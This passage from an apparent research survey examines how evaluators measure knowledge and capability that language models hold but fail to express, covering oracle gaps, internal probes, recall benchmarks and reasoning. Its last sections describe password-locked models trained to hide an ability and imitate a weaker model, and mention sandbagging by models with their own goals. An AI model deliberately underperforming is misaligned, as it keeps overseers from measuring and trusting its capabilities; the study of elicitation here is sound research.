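*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) studied a current recogniser with an error rate of 6.02% and an oracle error of 4.44% with 16 candidates and 3.53% with 128. Eleven ways of choosing among 16 candidates using the recogniser's own scores and internal signals gave no significant improvement. Those scores also became worse at ordering the candidates as the lists grew. Adding RoBERTa, a language model that scored how plausible each transcript was as English, cut the error on a separate set of recordings from 5.96% to 5.42%. This modest gain suggests that the recogniser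 itself lacked the information needed to choose, so using its scores more cleverly would not have helped much. Something similar may be true of a model judging its own answers when its bias persists after many rounds of scoring.

### How the split depends on the pool

In all these experiments, the division between generation and selection failures applies only to the particular pools of answers sampled. If a model solves a question in 5% of attempts and its judge never picks the correct answer, the evaluator will usually record a generation failure with five attempts but almost always a selection failure with 128, even though the model and judge are the same. Buvanesh and colleagues saw this effect in aggregate, as the gap between the selected answers and the oracle widened with pool size.

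The recoverable share also depends on the model and the sampling settings. When Hu repeated the GPQA-Diamond measurement with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell from 3.03% to 0.67%, because even more of the pools contained the same letter five times. A small oracle gap therefore doesn't show that a model is strong. Hu notes that a different prompt or a higher temperature could also change the figure. A report of selection failures needs to state the model, prompt and sampling settings, as well as the selector and the reference.

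Holding the pool fixed also leaves out how much computation selection uses. A judge that reads five long programs uses computation that could have generated more samples, and Hu makes no claim about which use is better. For a developer with a fixed budget, the fair comparison may be between a good selector with a small pool and a simple one with a large pool, which a fixed-pool experiment doesn't make.

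Finally, the design leaves out systems that write new answers after seeing the old ones, which can exceed the original ceiling. In *A spelling correction model for end-to-end speech recognition* (2019), a model that rewrote each of eight candidate transcripts in eight ways cut the oracle error almost in half. But new answers can also be worse. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly shows a model some of its earlier answers and asks it to combine and improve them. On programming problems, increasing the pool from 8 to 128 answers lowered final accuracy by six points. On one problem, 5.8% of the initial answers called a tool that wasn't available, and after ten rounds of combining, 40% did. When SCORPIO scored the answers after each round and discarded the lower half, such answers almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

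## Experiments that supply the correct answer and see where the model ranks it

Neither grading samples nor comparing selectors can show whether a model would recognise a correct answer that it almost never produces. If the answer comes up once in 100,000 attempts, even a thousand samples will miss it 99% of the time.

An evaluator with the key can supply the missing answer and test the model on it in three ways, all of which Gekhman and colleagues used. If the model's token probabilities are available, the evaluator can calculate how likely the model was to write that answer without sampling. The evaluator can also ask the model whether the answer is correct, or examine the model's internal state as it processes the answer.

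### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, knowledge is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

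$K$ is one minus the ranking error that Buvanesh and colleagues used for sampled answers. By this definition, a model with $K = 1$ has perfect knowledge of the fact. $A$ can contain several wordings of the same answer, so a model that recognises "New York City" but not "NYC" gets a lower $K$.

The result depends on the score $S$. Three of the scores in the study are external, meaning they use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of writing the answer, $P(a \mid q)$. The second is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which keeps answers from scoring low just because they are long. The third, P(True), is calculated by prompting the model to label a proposed answer A for correct or B for incorrect, then dividing the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B.

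The fourth score is internal. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability, here the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

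They illustrate this with a question to Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google: which company produces the Volvo B58? It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for each candidate:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Per-token mean | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
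| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranked by probability, "Volvo" is above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none. P(True) ranks more pairs correctly, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, which counts as a failure. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. The model never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key, in 1,000 samples.

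The probe's highest score is below 0.5, so a system that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected all six. A perfect ranking therefore doesn't imply confidence in the correct answers. It can also happen by chance, since a random ordering of these six candidates would put both correct answers on top one time in 15.

### What a thousand samples missed

The study used about 1,700 questions asking who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents an artist or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these types because the answers are specific and hard to guess, unlike capitals or professions. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, then added the correct answer from the answer key if it was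 missing.

A fourth model compared every answer with the key, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. They estimate that exact text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, because the models worded them differently from the key. The key's wording was missing from 64% of the pools, but only 56% had no correct answer in any wording. An exact-match grader would therefore have wrongly counted about 8% of the pools as generation failures.

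The probe beat all three external scores for every model on every type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama). These differences are relative, so 40% could mean a rise from 50% of pairs to 70%. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models were better at judging answers than at producing them. Llama's gap was small largely because its P(True) was good, and its probe beat the other two scores by much more.

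In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the supplied answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where no other wording of the answer appeared and the answer's probability was below 1%. That is about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. In the rest, the probe ranked at least one wrong answer above the right one, so most of these failures could still be gaps in knowledge.

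Somewhat larger pools would probably not have changed the results much. On the questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

### How much accuracy the missing answers cost

The probe can also act as a selector. These are the average accuracies for the three models when each method chooses from the same 1,000 samples:

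| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no selection | 21.2% |
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Vote | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Probe | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the key's answer added | 32.0% |
| Oracle selection | 44.3% |

Selecting with the probe improved on the greedy answer by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12%. If every pool had included the key's answer, the relative gain would have been over 50%. No system that chooses among sampled answers could achieve the difference, which is about 40% of the greedy accuracy. A better sampler wouldn't necessarily achieve it either, because a sampler that found more correct answers would probably also find new wrong ones, and the probe might select some of those.

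The table also shows a larger, more ordinary loss. For about 21% of the questions, the pool held a correct answer but the probe chose a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues note that some of these correct answers may have been guesses.

Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least from selection, rising only from 22.7% to 23.7%. This can happen because $K$ counts every pair of one correct and one wrong answer, while a selector succeeds whenever the top-ranked answer is correct. Suppose there are two correct answers and three wrong ones. A model that ranks one correct answer first and the other last gets three of six pairs right, and its selector succeeds. A model that ranks a wrong answer first and the two correct ones next gets four of six pairs right, but its selector fails. So a high $K$ is evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't predict well how much a selector will help.

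### Whether the probe measures the model's knowledge

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might succeed because of what it learned in training rather than what the model knows. This question matters beyond this study because other researchers now rely on probes. For example, *LUMOS* (2026) uses a similar classifier to measure how much knowledge a model retains.

To test whether the probe had only memorised facts, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and works in the training questions separate from those in the test questions. They also trained classifiers on the text alone. These fitted the training examples almost perfectly but scored between 49% and 51% on new questions, where guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 64%, so it got some information from the model's hidden states, although it still judged more than a third of individual answers wrongly.

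It is harder to establish what a probe detects. It might detect that a question is easy, or that the model is recalling something, without detecting that a particular answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training their probe mainly on questions the model could already answer, with a correct and a wrong answer to each. If they had used correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, the probe could have learned to recognise questions the model knew.

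Measuring knowledge within each question also helps, because when answers come from different questions, the difficulty of the question is already a strong clue to whether an answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), hidden states improved on a predictor that combined several kinds of output information in all four tests, but the chance of scoring a correct response above an incorrect one rose by only 0.2 to 6 percentage points. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) took difficulty into account and found that, early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions but could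 still separate two answers to the same question, which is the kind of comparison that $K$ makes.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain information particular to that model. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. On the full test sets, the other models' states generally worked about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. Where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This supports the idea of private factual knowledge, but the effect is modest, and the result gives no reason to expect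 that a model's hidden states contain the answers to mathematics problems it gets wrong.

### Whether the outputs had a fair chance

Hidden knowledge, as defined here, requires the internal score to beat every possible external one. Nobody can test every external score, so a claim of hidden knowledge always depends on how good the tested ones were. (The same is true in the other direction, because a better probe might find more.)

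In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe a model whose output probabilities contained information that its answers did not. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model said YES every time and so scored 50%. Yet its preference for YES over NO was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the preference was stronger for the valid one 89% of the time, and an internal probe ranked such pairs correctly 96% of the time. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the output probabilities, but the model's cut-off for saying YES was in the wrong place. Fitting a new cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities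 shrank to less than one percentage point.

This objection is serious for studies that compare a probe with a model's stated answer. For instance, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose, and treats the difference between them as a gap between knowledge and prediction. The objection is less damaging to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because P(True) ranks answers by probability and moving a cut-off can't change the ranking.

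Villuri and colleagues also found, perhaps more importantly, that replacing YES and NO with arbitrary letters almost completely reversed a 4-billion-parameter model's output ranking in one version of the prompt, even though the model ranked conclusions very well with the original words. P(True) also uses letter answers. It was the best external score in Inside-Out, so its rankings can't have been reversed that badly across the board, but plain words or a few worked examples might have improved it and narrowed the gap with the probe. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions, while the external scores had no training. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the external scores together, using the same questions.

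### Whether supplied answers stand out

The supplied answer comes from a database, while the model generates the competing answers. If their styles differ, a probe could score the supplied answer higher because of its style rather than its correctness.

This concern is reasonable given how Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe. The correct examples were greedy answers that matched the key exactly, and the wrong ones were samples at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd wording. The probe may have learned in part to give higher scores to tidy answers in the style of the key. Villuri and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind when models wrote out logical conclusions. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, because the models' failures were often fragments.

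The answers in Inside-Out are mostly short names, which leave less room for such clues. If correct answers had an obvious style, the classifiers that used only text should have beaten chance, but they didn't. The probe also can't simply have been picking the most probable answers, because the never-sampled answers had very low probabilities. When the researchers ranked candidates by probability, adding the key's answer never increased the share of questions with a perfect ranking. These checks rule out the simpler explanations, but a probe could still respond to something in the hidden states that simple text classifiers miss.

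The probe might also rank the correct answer first by elimination. If the model's states indicate only that all of its own answers are doubtful, any plausible added answer might come first. A control could test for both problems by adding a wrong answer taken from the key to another question of the same type, such as the author of a different book, and measuring how often the probe ranks it first. If that almost never happened, the 9% figure would be much more convincing. If it happened on 5% of questions, more than half of the apparent cases of hidden knowledge could be artefacts.

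### Looking for the answer among likely tokens

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler test that needs neither a probe nor a large pool. A model asked for the capital of Washington state may answer "Seattle" while also giving a high probability to "Olympia". The paper's measure, Hits@k, records a hit if any of the $k$ most probable tokens when the model answers matches the correct answer. The paper tests nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions about general facts, films and books.

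Hits@k rises quickly with $k$. On questions about the most popular entities in DBPedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B's greedy answers were right 9.8% of the time. Its Hits@k was 48.3% for the top five tokens, 61.3% for the top ten and 90.5% for the top hundred. (The paper's text gives 57.9% for the top five, which is higher than any top-five figure for this model in its tables.) Tao and colleagues conclude that models retain far more knowledge than they express.

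That conclusion is doubtful because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. "Johnson" matches "Anderson", and "New" matches "New York" even if the model would have continued with "Orleans". As with a faulty grader, the chance of a false match grows with the number of tokens checked. If each token had a 2% chance of matching by accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one match would be 10% among five tokens and 87% among a hundred. But likely tokens aren't random, and a wrong answer of the right type will often share letters with the correct one.

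Tao and colleagues defend the measure by noting that the gap appears across subjects and that Hits@k ranks the models differently from accuracy. Neither point rules out chance, because accidental matches would also occur in every subject and could also change the ranking. One difference in ranking looks like a warning sign. On questions about the most popular films, LLaMA3-70B was slightly ahead of LLaMA3-8B with five tokens (34.7% against 33.6%), but with a hundred tokens the smaller model led by 69.7% to 56.9%. Perhaps the smaller model knows more about films, as Tao and colleagues' interpretation implies, but it might just spread its probability over more varied tokens. Their paper gives no chance baseline to help decide between these explanations. An evaluator could get one by pairing each list of tokens with the answer to a different question of the same type and counting the hits.

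A stricter rule would also help by no longer counting "Johnson" as a match for "Anderson". *ConceptFormer* (2025), which studies how models use facts from databases, uses a rule that counts a hit only if every token of the answer is among the top $k$ at its own position.

Tao and colleagues ran another experiment that is easier to interpret. They instructed models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know, and more than half of LLaMA3-8B's responses to the DBPedia questions were uninformative. When a model answered "unsure", the researchers instead took the most probable informative token and had the model complete an answer from it. Accuracy on the questions about popular entities rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for LLaMA3-70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B.

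These are complete answers, so accidental overlaps in spelling are much less of a problem. For LLaMA3-70B at least, allowing the model to abstain masked a good deal of knowledge. But the smaller LLaMA model gained only 3.8 points, compared with a 38-point difference between its accuracy and its Hits@5. The method follows only one alternative token, so it may miss correct answers that begin with the third- or fourth-ranked token. Completing an answer from each of the top five tokens and grading all five against the key would give a more reliable estimate than matching characters.

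### Larger and more recent models

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so most of this research uses small open models. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Qwen3-32B with 200 samples per question. The probe again ranked answers better than every external score on all four types of question, with an average gap of 12.5%. That is close to the 14% for Llama, which is a quarter of the size, and far below the 57% for Gemma, which is about the same size as Llama. Over this range, differences between model families seem to matter more than size. But in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the gap nearly vanished as models from a single family grew, so larger models might also have less hidden knowledge.

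There is better evidence that frontier models know facts they fail to produce than that they have hidden knowledge in the narrow sense. Calderon and colleagues asked such models questions in different ways and found that they encode nearly all of the facts tested but fail to recall many of them. Their method doesn't involve hidden states, so it can't show whether those states reveal more than the output probabilities do.

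Frontier models also usually reason before they answer, whereas the models in Inside-Out had to return only a name. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, letting the smallest model reason first raised its accuracy from 50% to 90%, which a probe on its hidden states had reached without any reasoning. That was a logic task, and reasoning may help less with recalling who wrote an obscure book. An evaluator looking for knowledge missing from a frontier model's answers should therefore compare any probe with the model's answers after reasoning, not only with its immediate answers.

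## Experiments that change the question or the model to recover a missing answer

When a model keeps failing on a question, an evaluator can, for example, reword the question, give the model time to reason before answering, or train it further, and then ask again. If the model then gives the correct answer, and the change did not supply it, the earlier failure was not a capability gap.

It is often hard to tell whether a change supplied the answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it does a task well, and *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but putting a French–English dictionary in the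 prompt is not. Most changes fall in between. A passage from an encyclopedia, a list of options and a few worked examples all contain some information, and the evaluator has to judge whether it was enough to produce the answer.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues applied this approach to factual questions. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. Two tasks test whether the model has stored, or encoded, the fact. In both, the model reads the article up to the point where Paterson's name would appear, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. Four tasks test recall by asking questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different words,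 and two reverse the question to ask for the band. The other four tasks test recognition with multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

The model answers each question eight times. Its grade, $g(q)$, is the share of its gradable answers that are correct, and it passes if the grade is above one half. Let $\mathcal{E}_f$ be the two encoding tasks for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four recall questions. Then

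$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

So passing one of the two encoding tasks is enough to count a fact as encoded, but the model must pass all four recall questions to know it. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without thinking (reasoning text that the model writes before it answers), because a model that can think might work out a fact it has not stored. They tested recall both ways. These are the results for four of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts:

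| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. Very few of the models' failures involved facts they had not encoded.

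The gap depends partly on the definitions. Suppose a model passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 99% of the facts, which requires passing at least one of two tasks, but as knowing only 66% of them, which requires passing all four of four. Real tasks about the same fact aren't independent, so this overstates the effect, but some of the gap between GPT-5's 95% and 62% probably comes from the stricter rule for recall. One of the encoding tasks uses nearly the same question as one of the recall tasks, with the passage added. Comparing the pass rates on those two would be a cleaner test of how much the passage helps.

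In the Gemma 3 family, direct recall improved with size, rising from 6% of encoded facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 47% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Calderon and colleagues also conclude, however, that making a model larger doesn't necessarily improve its recall. The share of all facts that were encoded but not directly recalled did rise, from 13.5% to 40%, but this was because the larger model had encoded far more facts.

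Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only about 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. (The paper also gives the second range as 5–15%, but GPT-5-mini's results work out at about 19%.) Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mostly helps a model find facts it has stored, rather than work out new ones. This is plausible, since the questions need no chain of deductions, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 facts it had not encoded, and a fact that a model can't complete even when given the article is likely to be hard however the model approaches it.

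### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of five points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. For this model, at least, most errors on rare facts seem to be failures of recall, although researchers have often taken such errors as a sign that the model never learned the facts.

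Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, so the difference shrank to 12.5 points. The gain was larger for rare facts because there were more failures to recover. Thinking recovered a smaller share of them, 55% compared with 73% for popular facts.

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the article and 74% when they were reversed. With thinking enabled, it recalled roughly 70% of the facts it had missed in each direction, which reduced the gap from nine points to two.

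Since models did no worse on reversed questions when they only had to recognise the answer, Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have stored the link in both directions. But the multiple-choice results are also compatible with a model that has stored the link in only one direction. When asked which of four bands Bobby Paterson helped form, such a model can recall each band's bassist and check whether it is Paterson. This uses the link in its original direction, from band to bassist, which the model can't do until it is given the band's name.

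### Cues in the passage and clues in the options

The encoding tasks include about 116 words of context on average, which might be enough for a model to guess some answers. Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the passage and used another model to screen out facts that looked trivial or guessable, but they did not measure how often a model that had never seen a fact could complete it. Gemma 3 1B's results give a rough indication. It completed only 14.3% of the facts, including any it had memorised, so a weak model can rarely complete a fact from the context alone. A stronger model would guess better. Guessing could be measured by using articles about events after the model's training data ends and counting how often the model still completes the sentence.

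Random guessing has little effect on the results of the recognition tasks. A model guessing among four options would get more than half of eight answers right less than 3% of the time, and would do so on both wordings of a question less than 0.1% of the time.

Elimination is a bigger problem. The options for the bassist of Love and Money are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. The question states that the bassist joined three former members of Friends Again, and Grant and Kerr were two of them. A model that has learned who was in Friends Again can rule out both, even if it has learned nothing about Paterson. If it then chooses at random between the other two, it will pass 36% of the time, and if it always picks the same one, it will pass on about half of such questions. In the reversed version, the question rules out one of the four options, Friends Again.

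### Judging without having to remember

Even without such clues, a model may be better at judging answers than at producing them for reasons unrelated to memory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* with two tasks. Each prompt contained 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task, the model listed every word that satisfied the rule. In the other, it judged the words one at a time. Because both tasks showed the model all the candidates, neither required it to recall a fact. A short program can compute the answer key exactly.

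The models were still much better at judging than at listing. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. F1 combines the share of accepted words that are right with the share of right words that the model accepts, and a perfect score is 1. With whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", Qwen2.5-72B judged perfectly but scored only 0.79 when listing.

Part of the difference came from the answer format. When a 14-billion-parameter model marked every word in a fixed form instead of writing a free list, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still below its judging score of 0.76. Even the 3-billion-parameter model could write the rule as a short program that selected almost exactly the right words, so its errors came from applying the rule to the whole list at once.

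Reasoning removed most of the remaining listing failures. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 when listing without reasoning and 0.98 with it, about the same as when judging. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets the model check the words one at a time before it writes the list. GPT-5.1's listing failures were therefore not a capability gap, although they would have looked like one in a test that allowed only immediate answers.

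This weakens the inference that a model has stored an answer but can't recall it when it recognises the answer but doesn't produce it. It doesn't refute Calderon and colleagues, because their questions ask for a single name, so the model has no list to complete. A control could include the four candidates in two versions of the prompt, with the model writing out the answer in full in one and judging each candidate separately in the other. Recall could not explain any difference between the two versions.

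### Why thinking brings answers back

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions. The researchers tested three models that can answer with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled 100 answers per question on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both sets. The gap often widened with more attempts, and in some cases coverage nearly doubled. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that had not appeared in 100 attempts without it, rather than only making the usual correct answers more frequent.

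Breaking complicated questions into steps doesn't explain the gain. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, one of the two sets, need only a single fact, and the rest showed no sign of benefiting more.

To find another explanation, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching on the reasoning mode. It probably also came from the extra computation the model does for every token it processes, whatever the token is. On SimpleQA-Verified, the gain peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never matched real reasoning.

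The content of the reasoning also matters. Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and added the rest to a new prompt with reasoning off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when given filler of similar length instead of the facts. Across both sets of questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the coverage that reasoning had added.

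This experiment comes close to giving the model the answer. The researchers removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the correct name could still appear elsewhere in the list, and the model might only have had to recognise it. The model had no such help with the original reasoning, which it wrote entirely itself. The evidence that reasoning recovers missing answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that related facts explain why. Removing every mention of the answer would help settle this, though it would also remove some useful facts.

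Higher coverage could also come from more varied guesses, so Calderon and colleagues checked how consistently the models answered each question correctly. Thinking increased the number of questions that models trained to think got right on almost every attempt, which lucky guesses can't explain. The larger Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, got more questions right at least once but became less consistent, so guessing may account for much of their gain.

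Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller effect. In a simulation, keeping only reasoning that contained at least one fact and no false ones raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, though a system with web search could look up the answer instead.

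Turning on reasoning may not be enough to get a model's best recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. They found that, by default, the models do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. An evaluator who tries only one reasoning setting may therefore mistake a recall failure for missing knowledge.

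### Supplying one part of the task

If a task has several parts, the evaluator can supply one of them and see whether the model manages the rest. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, did this with 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Each of 28 models answered each question alone and then again with the relevant rule in the prompt. Leaving out unsuitable questions and cases where the model declined to answer, this gave 3,398 pairs of answers:

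| | Right with the rule | Wrong with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 2,607 | 26 ("distracted") |
| **Wrong without it** | 684 ("recall failure") | 81 ("reasoning failure") |

Recall failures made up 86% of the pairs with at least one wrong answer, so in most of these pairs the models could apply the rule once they had it.

Sometimes applying the rule meant little more than copying from it. One question was whether a clinic may advertise with patients' testimonials, and what the maximum penalty is for an individual. The rule includes the penalty, $60,000. Only 12 of the 28 models got both parts right without the rule, but all of them did with it. Epstein found 37 questions where the rule contained part of the answer word for word. Recall failures made up 92% of the failed pairs on those questions and 81% on the others. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on copying,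 though a rule can also make a yes-or-no answer obvious without stating it.

"Recall failure" has a broader meaning in Epstein's experiment than in WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues use it for facts that the model has stored. Epstein's experiment can't distinguish a stored rule from one the model never learned. On one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong without the rule, and 25 gave the old recommendation. With the new rule in the prompt, all 28 were right. The models may have learned the old rule and never seen the new one, so the experiment shows that they could follow the new rule when given it, not that they already knew it.

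The small number of reasoning failures is also uncertain. An earlier version of the benchmark had 168, many of which were correct answers worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". Epstein gave nine of the affected questions fixed lists of options, and reasoning failures on those questions fell from 107 to 16. Removing the wording problem caused some of that fall, but making the questions easier may also have contributed, and the data can't separate the two effects. Two identical runs of one model also disagreed on 2.8% of answers, while reasoning failures and distracted answers made up only 2.4% and 0.8% of the pairs.

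Chen and colleagues had models write tests for programming problems. As in Hu's comparison of selectors, many of the tests rejected correct programs. For one model, only 21% of its test sets accepted a known correct solution. The researchers then ran that solution on the model's inputs and replaced the model's wrong expected outputs with the real ones. The share of usable test sets rose to 69%, and these still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. So the model was good at choosing inputs to test but bad at working out what the program should return.

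### Models with a known hidden ability

In all these experiments, the evaluator doesn't know in advance what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a known hidden ability. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The trained model's performance with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. The researchers then tried to restore that performance without the password by fine-tuning the model (training it further).

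On tasks that require a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single correct example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on either mathematics or programming helped restore performance in the other.

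Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden ability, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, recovered most of the programming ability. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because it then produced few correct answers to reinforce.

Training on good examples was therefore the most dependable of the training methods. But nobody can write those examples if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it, which is when an evaluator might most need the method. The study did not test how well prompting worked, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning or prompting is better.

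Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to restore. The researchers had trained them to hide an ability they already had, and a small amount of later training may be easy to undo. In a small artificial task, models that had learned to hide the ability from the start needed two to four times as many examples to restore it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that models that underperform because of their own goals or their reasoning about their situation may be harder to elicit than password-locked ones.

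### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

A model might improve because it learned something new from the examples. This objection applies less to the password experiments, because the researchers knew that the ability was there. One worked solution also seems unlikely to teach a model to program. The strongest evidence against the objection is that models trained on a weaker model's answers became more accurate than the weaker model. The extra accuracy can't have come from copying those answers.

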